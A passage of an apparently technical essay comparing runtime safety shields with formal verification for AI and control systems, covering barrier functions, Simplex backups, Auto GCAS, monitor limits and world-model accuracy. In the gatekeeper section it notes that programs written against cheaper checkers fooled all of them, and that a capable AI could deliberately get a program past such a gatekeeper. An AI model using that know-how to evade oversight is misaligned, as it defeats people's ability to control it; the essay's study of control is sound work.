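distance to the obstacle > vT + (A + D)T²/2 + (v + (A + D)T)² / (2(B − D)).

At 20 metres per second, with maximum braking B = 8, maximum acceleration A = 2, maximum disturbance D = 1 and time step T = 0.5, the car needs about 29 metres to stop but may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 43 metres away. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can check a proof that a car following this rule never hits the obstacle. It can also turn the proved model into a test that runs at each step, and a learning algorithm may then choose freely among the actions that pass. Fulton and Platzer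 require the rule to allow for the worst disturbance rather than a typical one, because even one with a probability of 5% may well occur on a long drive.

### Shields synthesised from temporal logic

Many rules concern sequences of events, and for those it is easier to write a formula than to list failure states. Linear temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use it to specify the behaviour of a valve that fills a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The rule for closing it reads:

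always: if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it is also closed at the two steps after that.

Software translates the formulas into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how long the valve has been in its current setting. It then combines the automaton with a rough model of the tank, in which an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The result is a game with 602 states. At each turn the environment chooses how the water flows within those limits, and then the controller sets the valve. The safe set contains the states from which the controller can avoid failure whatever the environment does, and the same removal procedure as before finds it.

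The resulting shield enforces two thresholds that were not written into the specification. It prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flows out, which would bring a tank holding 94 litres to its limit. When the water runs low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away before a closed valve may open again.

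The shield is synthesised in advance, before the system runs. For the tank, this took less than a second. At each step, the shield only updates its position in the game and looks up which actions lead to safe states.

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the controller, where it lists the safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces any unsafe choice. Replacement also works with a controller that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. They prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, and that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation.

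Researchers tested the idea on learning systems, which normally learn what is dangerous by trying it. In one simulation, a neural network learned to drive a car around a block without hitting the walls. The shield took two seconds to compute. With the shield, the car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The test environments were small, and the researchers could accurately describe the dangerous part of each one.

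A common alternative is to penalise crashes heavily and let the learner work out how to avoid them. Massiani and colleagues prove that there is always a finite penalty large enough that every controller optimal under it avoids failure wherever possible. But the theorem covers only optimal controllers, so it doesn't guarantee safety while the system is still learning or if learning stops short of the optimum. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tried, a learner with a large penalty and no shield also scored lower than the shielded one.

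### Reachability analysis

Forward reachability analysis computes every state that a system with a particular controller could reach from its starting states. Computers can rarely find this set exactly, so they compute a larger set that certainly contains it. If the larger set contains no failure states, then neither does the exact one. Schilling, in *To safe AI control systems in three steps*, gives the example of a small vehicle steered by a neural network with 500 hidden units. The computed set covers every run from the allowed starting states, while the simulation covers only 42 runs. Precision has to be traded off against scale, and a loose estimate can include failure states that the system would never reach.

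This forward calculation depends on the controller, so it belongs to the verification framing. To build a shield, engineers work backwards from the failure states and assume the best possible control at every moment. The Hamilton–Jacobi method does this for continuous systems, in effect applying the removal procedure on a fine grid.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes the method's use on a rebuilt Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over unless its motors balance it. The state has three variables: forward speed, tilt, and the rate at which the tilt changes. The specification limits tilt to 15 degrees either way, and the motors accept at most 15 volts in either direction. Checking tilt alone would have been inadequate, because a Segway still within 15 degrees may be falling too fast for its motors to catch it. The engineers used a grid of 75 points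 per variable, or 421,875 in all, to compute the states from which the motors could still keep the machine within its limits.

This calculation happens before the machine is switched on, so at run time a shield only has to look up the current state. But the grid grows quickly with each added variable, and a fourth at the same resolution would bring it to about 32 million points.

### Control barrier functions

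A shield that only knows whether a state is safe has to intervene abruptly at the edge of the safe set. A control barrier function lets it intervene gradually. The function, h, assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter then allows only those control inputs u for which h does not fall too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. With α(h) = h, for example, h can shrink no faster than e⁻ᵗ, so a system that starts inside never crosses zero. If noise pushes the system outside, h is negative and the inequality forces it to rise, which drives the system back.

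For a car with brakes of strength b, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance left over after an emergency stop. Since d falls at rate v and v changes at rate u, the inequality with α(h) = h becomes

u ≤ −b + b·h/v.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second with b = 8 needs 25 metres to stop. At 45 metres from the wall, the limit on u is 0, so the driver may hold the speed but not increase it. At 35 metres the car must brake with at least half strength, and at 25 metres it must brake fully. Full braking always satisfies the inequality inside the safe set, so the filter always has an allowed input. The simpler choice h = d would not guarantee this, because no brake can change a car's speed instantly.

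The designer must find h beforehand. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find which of the inputs that satisfy the inequality is closest to the main controller's output. If that output already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

On the Segway, the engineers fitted a polynomial to the safe set computed on the grid and used it as h. A small onboard computer solved the optimisation problem in 0.4 milliseconds on average. The filter kept the machine within its 15-degree tilt limit when they commanded it to tilt further, and kept it upright when someone kicked it. Without the filter, it exceeded the limit in the first test and fell over in the second. These results are good evidence for the method, but the polynomial only approximates the computed set, so a strict guarantee for this machine would also need a bound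 on the error of the fit.

### A trusted backup controller

For a complicated system, both the safe set and a barrier function may be too hard to compute. The Simplex architecture avoids computing either. It pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one, and switches to the simple one when safety is at risk. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes Simplex as a common basis for deploying learned controllers, including in self-driving cars.

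In the version that Hobbs and colleagues call implicit, the switch decides by simulation. Before letting an action through, it predicts the state that would follow and simulates the backup controller from there for T seconds. The action passes if

- the simulated run never enters a failure state, and
- it ends in a *backup set*, a small set of states where the system can stay safely for as long as necessary.

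A car's backup set might contain the states in which it is parked off the road. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its backup set might be a circle it can fly repeatedly, and a spacecraft's might be a safe orbit. Engineers have to design the backup controller and prove that the backup set is safe before the system runs. At each step, the computer simulates one manoeuvre.

For the cart, with braking as the backup and the parked states as the backup set, this test gives exactly the safe set in the table. It usually gives a smaller set, because it classifies a state as unsafe if the chosen manoeuvre would fail there, even if another would work. For example, if a car's only backup is braking, the test rejects states where the car couldn't stop before an obstacle but could swerve around it. Designers can enlarge the set by adding manoeuvres, which requires more simulation, or by simulating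 further ahead, which makes the predictions less accurate.

The best-documented example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths. Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin. If the two meet, it takes over and performs the manoeuvre, then returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

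Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. During the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system had gone into service in late 2014. In testing, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. By the arithmetic of the previous section, that bounds its failure rate at about 0.2% in the conditions flown. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, credits it with saving ten pilots in nine F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой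 предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon install it on its F-16s.

The main controller in all these cases was a human, whom nobody knows how to verify. Auto GCAS's test does not depend on whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented, only on the aircraft, the terrain and the backup manoeuvre.

### What a monitor can enforce

A shield can handle even the program from the previous section, which crashes the cart if some other program halts. The shield lets the program run, but brakes instead of carrying out any command that would make a crash unavoidable, so it doesn't have to work out whether the program is safe.

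This ability has limits. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program's steps and can only halt the program can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to decide from what has happened so far. If it stops every unacceptable run and never stops an acceptable one, then each unacceptable run begins with a finite series of steps after which the monitor halts it. No acceptable run can begin with the same steps, because the monitor would halt that run too. Schneider and Alpern had defined a safety property in 1985 as one for which every unacceptable run has such a beginning.

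A monitor cannot enforce all of these rules. It must be able to compute whether the next step is a violation and, if so, prevent it. For instance, it cannot enforce a deadline by halting the program, because time still passes. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider added in 2006 that the monitor's own intervention must comply with the rule. If every possible correction would violate the rule, the monitor cannot enforce it.

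A liveness property, such as "the cart eventually reaches the wall", doesn't specify when a monitor should intervene, even if the monitor is a shield that can replace actions and drive the cart itself.

A deadline changes this. "The cart reaches the wall within six steps, without crashing" is a safety property, because a late cart violates it at the end of step six. (The cart may touch the wall, at d = 0, as long as it can stop there.) Adding a step counter to the state lets the removal procedure also discard every state from which the cart would arrive late. Starting from rest at distance 10, exactly three sequences of speeds remain:

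- 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 1
- 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1
- 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1

With a deadline of five steps, the procedure removes the starting state, so no shield could meet the deadline. With six, the shield in effect drives the cart and leaves the driver almost nothing to decide. A shield can therefore guarantee that a task gets done only if its builders can already solve the task within their model. That is feasible for a cart, but people mostly want AI for tasks they cannot specify and solve in advance.

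It is easier to guarantee that the task stays possible than to guarantee that it gets done. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* points out that most existing filters protect the vehicle and ignore its mission. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves the remaining checkpoints within reach and budget. "The mission can still succeed" is a safety property, since a vehicle loses its last chance at an identifiable moment. But without a deadline or a budget, a vehicle can satisfy this property forever by staying parked.

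Barrier filters can also include the task, as a second inequality that pulls the system towards its goal. Because there might be no input that satisfies both inequalities, Ames and colleagues keep the safety one strict and let the optimiser relax the task one at a penalty. The system can then remain safe but get stuck before it reaches its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how the filter can create unintended resting points where the system settles. For example, a robot whose goal lies directly behind an obstacle may drive up to the obstacle and stop.

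### How shields go wrong

Probably the easiest mistake is to build a shield that checks only one step ahead. It blocks an action only if the next state is a failure. At (9, 3) this shield lets the driver speed up to (5, 4), because the cart has not crashed there. It then allows braking twice, after which every command causes a crash and it has to block them all. Massiani and colleagues likewise point out that, for controllers in general, a rule that only forbids failure states may become impossible to obey.

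A longer look-ahead helps only if it is long enough. For a cart with a top speed of 4, the procedure settles after three passes, so the shield must confirm that the cart can survive three more steps after the proposed one. A cart with a higher top speed needs a longer look-ahead. With the backup set in the Simplex test, there is no need to guess the length, because a simulated run can stop once the cart is safely parked.

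Shields also fail when they have no fallback left, so every action they permit has to keep one available. Ames and colleagues describe six robots that monitored an area for longer than their simulated batteries could last. Each robot's barrier function was its remaining charge, minus a reserve, minus the energy it would need to reach a charging station. The filter let a robot move freely until that number approached zero, then sent it back to recharge. If the filter had checked only that the battery was not yet empty, it would have left robots stranded without enough charge to reach a station.

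A fallback can become unavailable for reasons outside the state that the shield tracks. Auto GCAS does not take over when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. It also does not take over when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.

At the other extreme, a shield can be so strict that the system does nothing. Suppose the cart's track is wet and the brake may fail at any step, leaving the speed unchanged. If the model puts no limit on how often this happens, it includes a run in which the brake fails every time. Every moving cart can then crash, so the procedure keeps only the states in which the cart is parked, and the resulting shield is correct but never lets the cart move.

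Engineers can fix this by assuming that the brake fails at most once per run. The worst case is then a failure at the current speed, which adds v units to the stopping distance. A state is safe when d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, so a cart at speed 3 needs 6 units instead of 3. The cart can move again, but the guarantee now depends on the brake not failing twice in a run.

Constraints that are too strict can also reduce safety, because people switch off a system that gets in their way. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers ranked their requirements accordingly: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. In a 1995 study of what counts as interference, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from this that a takeover would not bother pilots if it came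 less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which recovery was possible. To intervene that late, the system must predict the recovery accurately, because an error of two seconds in the wrong direction would be fatal.

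## Whether checking each step costs less

A shield does little computation at run time. To decide whether the cart may speed up from speed 3, it only has to check that the distance is at least 10. It doesn't have to consider what the driver would do next or in some other state, whereas a proof about the driver has to cover every state the driver can reach. But someone must compute the safe set, which gives the threshold of 10, before the cart moves. Whether control takes less computation than verification depends mostly on how hard the safe set is to compute.

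### What a shield can leave out

Computing a shield requires only the world model and the safety specification, not the AI itself. The cart has 65 states whether its driver is ten lines of code or a neural network with a trillion parameters. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) argues that building a shield usually takes less computation than verifying the whole system, because the builder models only what bears on safety and treats the AI as a black box. A company can therefore build a shield even if its supplier keeps the AI's parameters secret, whereas the usual ways of verifying a network need them.

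Checking each step saves little work when the driver is simple and the world is small. If the driver's action depends only on (d, v), a verifier can run the driver once in each of the 65 states and follow the transitions to see whether any lead to a crash. That takes about as much work as computing the safe set.

Checking each step takes much less work than verifying the finished system when the AI has a memory, because the verifier has to count the memory as part of the state. A language-model agent may react to anything in its transcript, and a transcript of only 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. To enforce the rule against sending email after reading a confidential file, a shield needs to track only whether the agent has read the file, which takes one bit.

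### Permission to refuse

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out what a gatekeeper can achieve if, like a shield, it may refuse whatever it cannot show to be safe. In his setting, an AI assistant writes programs, and the gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. A "step" here is a whole program, which is much harder to judge than a single command to the cart.

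The gatekeeper works from a rulebook in which every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check. Suppose a program must never open a certain safe. A rulebook can identify exactly the programs that break this rule, because the number of steps a program takes to open the safe is enough evidence. But Pérez-Acle uses the halting problem to prove that no rulebook can approve exactly the programs that never open it. One of his examples tries the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when he wrote. He ran it for a million steps and the safe stayed shut, but there could still be a counterexample further on.

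A time limit makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take a lot of computation. If no program may run for more than T steps, the gatekeeper can run each one for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. For any checker that reads the code instead and is much faster than the sandbox, Pérez-Acle constructs a program like Panigrahy and Sharan's, which runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker must therefore sometimes err, abstain, or take about as long as running the program.

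A gatekeeper that abstains can still be useful. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, perhaps because its users depend on them. It can then admit any set A that lies between the two:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet this condition exactly when some such A is decidable, meaning that a procedure can always tell whether a program is in A. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, it needs only a procedure that eventually confirms each member of A. The Linux kernel's gatekeeper for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the kernel, admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that would have done no harm.

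The gatekeeper can also leave finding a proof to whoever wrote the program. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the gatekeeper only has to check that proof. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* proposes a similar method for decisions, where each one would come with its own cryptographic proof that is quick to check.

The cruder a gatekeeper's list, the more safe machines it refuses. Pérez-Acle enumerated every machine of a simple type with three, four and five states, and tried the rule "admit a machine only if it contains no instruction to open the safe". The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe ones with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Better methods refuse fewer safe programs. When he tested his certificate methods on all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions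 in a small language, they could tell whether a program was safe in 98.2% of cases and made no mistakes.

He also drew 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and measured how often a short trial run misses a violation. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step trial missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step trial missed 2.9%, and a 32-step trial missed 0.2%. A 64-step trial missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and trials of 128 or more steps missed none.

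Programs written to defeat a checker gave the opposite result. Pérez-Acle built seven gatekeepers that did less work than a full run, including one that simulated half the allowed steps, and wrote a program against each. Every gatekeeper gave the wrong answer about the program written against it, at every time limit he tried. He concludes that the obstruction is adversarial and rarely arises in ordinary programs. That is reassuring about honest mistakes, but less so about a capable AI that wants to get a program past the gatekeeper and would not write it at random.

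A shield has trouble preventing a program from leaking a secret, because detecting a leak requires comparing two runs, one for each value of the secret, and the shield sees only one. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook for this rule can cover exactly the compliant programs or exactly the leaking ones. In practice, engineers replace the rule with a stricter one about a single run, such as a ban on sending email after reading a confidential file, and accept that it will also block harmless messages.

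A verifier can also refuse, by declining to certify, but its refusal is more disruptive. If nobody can certify a language model, its operators have to do without it or accept the risk, whereas a shield that cannot clear one action substitutes the fallback and the system carries on. This seems to me the best argument for control, though it assumes that a fallback exists and that the shield doesn't need it most of the time.

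### When building the shield is the harder job

A verifier checks an existing controller, while someone building a shield has to work out what a safe controller could do from every state. Schilling calls the search for a controller an "even harder problem" than checking one. Checking whether a given finite system obeys a formula in linear temporal logic, the language used to specify the hot-water tank, takes polynomial space, which means exponential time at worst. Arteche and Hermo (2021), in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*, cite the result that deciding whether any controller can obey the formula, whatever the environment does, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For n = 10, an exponential method that needs about 2ⁿ steps takes about a thousand, while a doubly exponential one that needs about 2 to the power 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰⁸.

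The two exponentials come from two translations, which *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) sets out:

1. Software turns the formula into an automaton that may guess what will happen later in the run. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula.
2. A controller has to act before it knows what the environment will do, so it cannot rely on such guesses. Removing them can make the automaton exponentially larger again.

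Shields mostly avoid this computation because they enforce only safety properties. For those, synthesis reduces to a game like the one for the tank, and *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) notes that software can solve such a game in time linear in the number of states and transitions in its graph. The removal procedure used for the cart is slower because it goes through all the remaining states on every pass. A faster version keeps a count, for each state, of the actions that still look safe. When it removes a state, it looks only at the actions that could lead there, subtracts each from its count only once, and removes any state whose count has fallen to zero, so it follows each transition backwards at most once.

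Checking a fixed controller also means searching a graph of states, so for a plain ban on bad events, synthesis and checking take about the same computation per state. The doubly exponential bound matters when the controller must also guarantee that a task gets done. A shield can leave the task to the AI, without a guarantee. If the task must be guaranteed too, it may take less computation to have the AI learn a controller and then verify it.

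### The number of states

A linear-time algorithm can still take too long if the graph is enormous. Ten variables with 100 possible values each give 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ states. A computer that handled a billion states per second would need over 3,000 years, and each further variable would multiply the time by 100. The number of states depends on the complexity of the world, not the size of the AI.

Verification can take less work than shielding because it only has to cover the states that one controller visits. A driver that never exceeds speed 1 visits at most 26 of the cart's 65 states, while a shield meant for any driver has to cover all 65.

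In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) tried to compute one shield for a line of three cars in which each follower must stay within 200 metres of the car ahead without hitting it. They stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. When they cut the maximum distance to 50 metres, the computation took 78 minutes.

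Computing a separate shield for each car took 3 seconds on the same reduced problem. Each follower's shield needs only the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. At first this failed, because a car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, and a damaged car comes to a halt and may then be unable to avoid hitting the car ahead. The researchers solved this by computing each shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit the one in front, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. With the full 200 metres, they then took 6.5 seconds to compute one shield that all nine followers in a line of ten could use. They call finding local rules that fit together like this "an art" and leave automating it to future work.

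Better coordinates can also help. The boundary of the cart's safe set, d = v(v − 1)/2, is a curve, so a coarse grid over d and v fits it badly. If we replace d with the distance left over after braking, m = d − v(v − 1)/2, the boundary becomes the straight line m = 0. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) develops this idea and concludes that many practical systems will need such a change of variables because they otherwise have too many states.

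Other methods save time by giving up some certainty. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that divides a continuous state space into cells and works out which cells the system can reach from each one. For the general systems it accepts, no algorithm can always determine this exactly, so the tool simulates from sample points in each cell. It may miss a rare transition, and the resulting shield could then allow an action that leads to failure. More samples make this less likely.

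Neural networks can replace the grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained networks to approximate the safe set on problems with up to 80 dimensions, where a grid would be impractical. But a learned boundary can be wrong, and *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that learned safe sets generally lack formal guarantees. *ConDR* (2026) reduces the danger by training the network to overestimate the unsafe region, so that its mistakes tend to be needless refusals. Guaranteeing this would require verifying the network that represents the safe set. Control was meant to avoid having to verify a network, though this one would probably be much smaller than the AI itself.

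These numbers apply only if someone has already chosen the right variables and knows how they change, which is a separate problem for an AI acting in the open world.

### How small risks add up

A shield that allows no risk at all within its model can run forever without weakening its guarantee. Often this is too strict, and the designers accept some small probability of failure. The bound T × p from the first section is no help once it reaches 1. If each step carries a risk of exactly p, whatever happened before, the probability of at least one failure in T steps is

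1 − (1 − p)ᵀ ≈ 1 − e^(−pT).

A one-in-a-million risk per step gives about a 63% chance of failure over a million steps. Keeping the total near 1% requires a risk of about one in a hundred million per step. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300 million trials without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to a verified system that fails at random with a known probability, so it doesn't favour either approach, but it counts against any safeguard whose designers argue only that each step is very unlikely to cause harm.

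*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) tests shields that limit the risk of each step separately. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world model that gives the probability of each outcome of an action.) One common design blocks an action only if it raises the probability of eventual failure by more than a set amount. In a simulated power-management task with a 1% limit on total risk, this shield allowed every action the agent proposed, so the agent failed 48% of the time, as it would have without a shield.

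Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can track the total failure probability and intervene only when the agent would exceed the allowed limit. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into room 1 or room 2. Each room offers one safe action and one that always causes failure, and the specification allows a total failure probability of 50%.

- An agent that is reckless only in room 1 fails half the time. It meets the specification, so the shield should leave it alone.
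- The same goes for an agent that is reckless only in room 2.
- An agent that is reckless in both rooms always fails, so the shield has to stop it in at least one of them.

In room 1 the shield observes a reckless choice, but not what the agent would have done in room 2. If it blocks the choice, it interferes with an acceptable agent. If it allows the choice and applies the same rule in room 2, the third agent always fails.

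A shield that permits no risk can work without information about the agent's policy, but one with a risk allowance would need that information to avoid unnecessary interference. In practice, the allowance can be divided in advance, for example by permitting reckless actions in room 1 but never in room 2. This keeps the guarantee but blocks some agents that would have stayed within the overall allowance.

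### Delay, lost performance and updates

Unlike a certified system, which can run without further checks, a shielded system needs a check at every step. The delay is usually small if the safe set is computed in advance. In tests by Heck and colleagues on models with up to 87,000 states, shields handled between about 700 and 3,000 checks per second, including the time to simulate the environment. A delay of about a millisecond would hardly affect an agent that takes a second to choose an action, but it might affect a drone making hundreds of adjustments per second.

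Lost performance can be much more serious. In a simulated corridor with slippery floors and a pit, one agent fell into the pit 12.5% of the time, well within the 20% its specification allowed. A classical shield, which blocks any avoidable risk, let through only 2% of this agent's proposed actions. A shield that divided a risk allowance in advance let through 97% and still guaranteed the 20% limit.

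How many actions the classical shield blocked also depended heavily on the agent. In the largest drone-delivery task, it let through 16% of actions from an agent trained only to deliver, but 98.7% from an agent trained to prefer safe choices. So training an AI to be careful is still worthwhile when the shield provides the guarantee, because the shield then has to block fewer actions.

How much work re-checking takes after an update depends on what has changed. If developers retrain the AI, they can keep the same shield as long as the available actions and the world model stay the same, but they have to redo a proof about the old network for the new one. If the safety rules change, this advantage largely disappears, because developers have to recompute an ordinary shield from scratch, just as they would have to repeat a proof. *Follow the STARs* (2025) points to an arrangement that takes even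 more work, in which developers build the specification into the policy itself and must synthesise a new policy whenever the objectives or conditions change.

Corsi and colleagues reduced the time needed to change the rules for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. They computed a shield for each possible obstacle beforehand, which took a few minutes. When the robot detects several obstacles, the software keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow, then removes any states left without a permitted action. The shield treats areas the robot can't yet see as unsafe. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than starting again, but a delay of seconds would still be too long for a car in traffic.

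### Which approach is cheaper

Checking each step takes fewer resources than certifying the finished system for some systems, and more for others. The table assumes that both approaches use the same specification, and that a usable world model exists wherever control is listed as the recommended approach.

| Kind of system | Cheaper approach | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A short conventional program with a written standard, such as a compression library | Verification | One proof covers all inputs, and the program then runs without any checks. |
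| A small, fixed controller used from a few known starting states | Usually verification | The proof needs only the states this controller visits, while a general shield must cover many more. |
| A large or frequently retrained AI in a world with few safety-relevant variables | Control | The safe set does not depend on the AI's size or memory, and it survives retraining. |
| Many machines whose safety rules split into local ones, such as a line of cars | Control | Several small shields take seconds where a joint one takes hours or days. |
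| An AI that writes programs for others to run | Control, with a conservative list of admissible programs and a sandbox | The gatekeeper can reject what it cannot judge, and the sandbox can block a forbidden operation when it occurs. |
| A controller that must guarantee finishing a complicated task | Often verification of one candidate | Checking a candidate against a temporal formula can be far easier than synthesising one. |
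| A system with ten or more closely coupled variables and no useful way to split them | Neither is reliably cheap | The grid is too large, and faster approximations weaken the guarantee. |
| A language model whose harm lies in the text it writes | Neither | Nobody has a formal specification of harmful text for a proof or a shield to use. |

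## What the world model must get right

The proof that a shield keeps the cart away from the wall applies to a real cart only if that cart moves as the model's two lines of arithmetic describe. A proof about a finished system also depends on an accurate model whenever it concerns what happens in the world, so choosing verification over control does not remove this dependence.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

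In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call any system with a quantitative guarantee of safety "guaranteed safe AI". The guarantee comes from a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The verifier can examine the whole AI in advance or approve each output as it comes, so the framework covers both verification and control. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if built successfully.

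| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
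| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Logical formulas that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules composed of parts that an AI writes and people audit | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
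| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Such a search, aimed first at the likeliest failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known measure of how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

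They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8 or higher. But a high level in one column does not make up for a low level in another. The verifier for the half-page proof that the cart never hits the wall is at level 10 because anyone can check the proof, but the proof provides no evidence about whether the real track is slippery.

A claim about an outcome, such as "the cart never hits the wall", needs a world model because it depends on how far the cart travels at each speed. A claim about outputs, such as "the driver never commands a speed above 3", doesn't need one because its truth doesn't depend on the floor the cart runs on.

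Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Engineers could examine the software alone to prove that it rejects every sequence on a fixed list. But screening is meant to prevent anyone from making a pathogen, and a dangerous sequence may not be on the list. To prove that approved sequences are harmless, the engineers would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

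A shield turns a claim about outcomes into a rule about outputs. For example, "never hit the wall" becomes "at speed 3, speed up only if the distance is at least 10", and the number 10 comes from the world model. If the model is wrong, the cart can crash even when the shield enforces this rule perfectly.

### A slippery floor

Post(s, a) is the set of states that can follow action a in state s according to the model. Write Real(s, a) for the states that can actually follow. The shield's guarantee carries over to the world if

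Real(s, a) ⊆ Post(s, a) for every safe state s and every action a that the shield permits there.

The shield has checked that every state in Post(s, a) is safe, so the next state is safe as long as Post(s, a) includes it. Adding transitions that never happen makes the shield stricter but leaves the guarantee intact, whereas a single missing transition can break it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little.

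Suppose the cart's floor can add one unit of slip to any step in which the cart moves. Braking from speed v takes v − 1 moving steps, so in the worst case the cart needs v − 1 extra units to stop. For any speed of at least 1, a state is then safe only if

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 + (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v + 2)/2.

| Speed | Safe distance, simple model | Safe distance, cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
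| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 |

The state (8, 4) is safe in the simple model, with two units to spare, but unsafe in the cautious one. If the cart slips at every moving step, a shield built on the simple model brakes at (8, 4), (4, 3) and (1, 2), and the cart still hits the wall at (−1, 1). The simple model classifies all three of these states as safe.

A shield built on the cautious model never lets the cart reach (8, 4), but it requires 14 units instead of 10 before the cart may speed up from 3 to 4, even when the floor is dry.

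If the floor slopes towards the wall, even a parked cart may slip one unit closer at every step, so no state is safe forever. The removal procedure from the section on shields removes all 65 states in 13 passes. The best available guarantee is that a cart parked 12 units away is safe for 12 steps.

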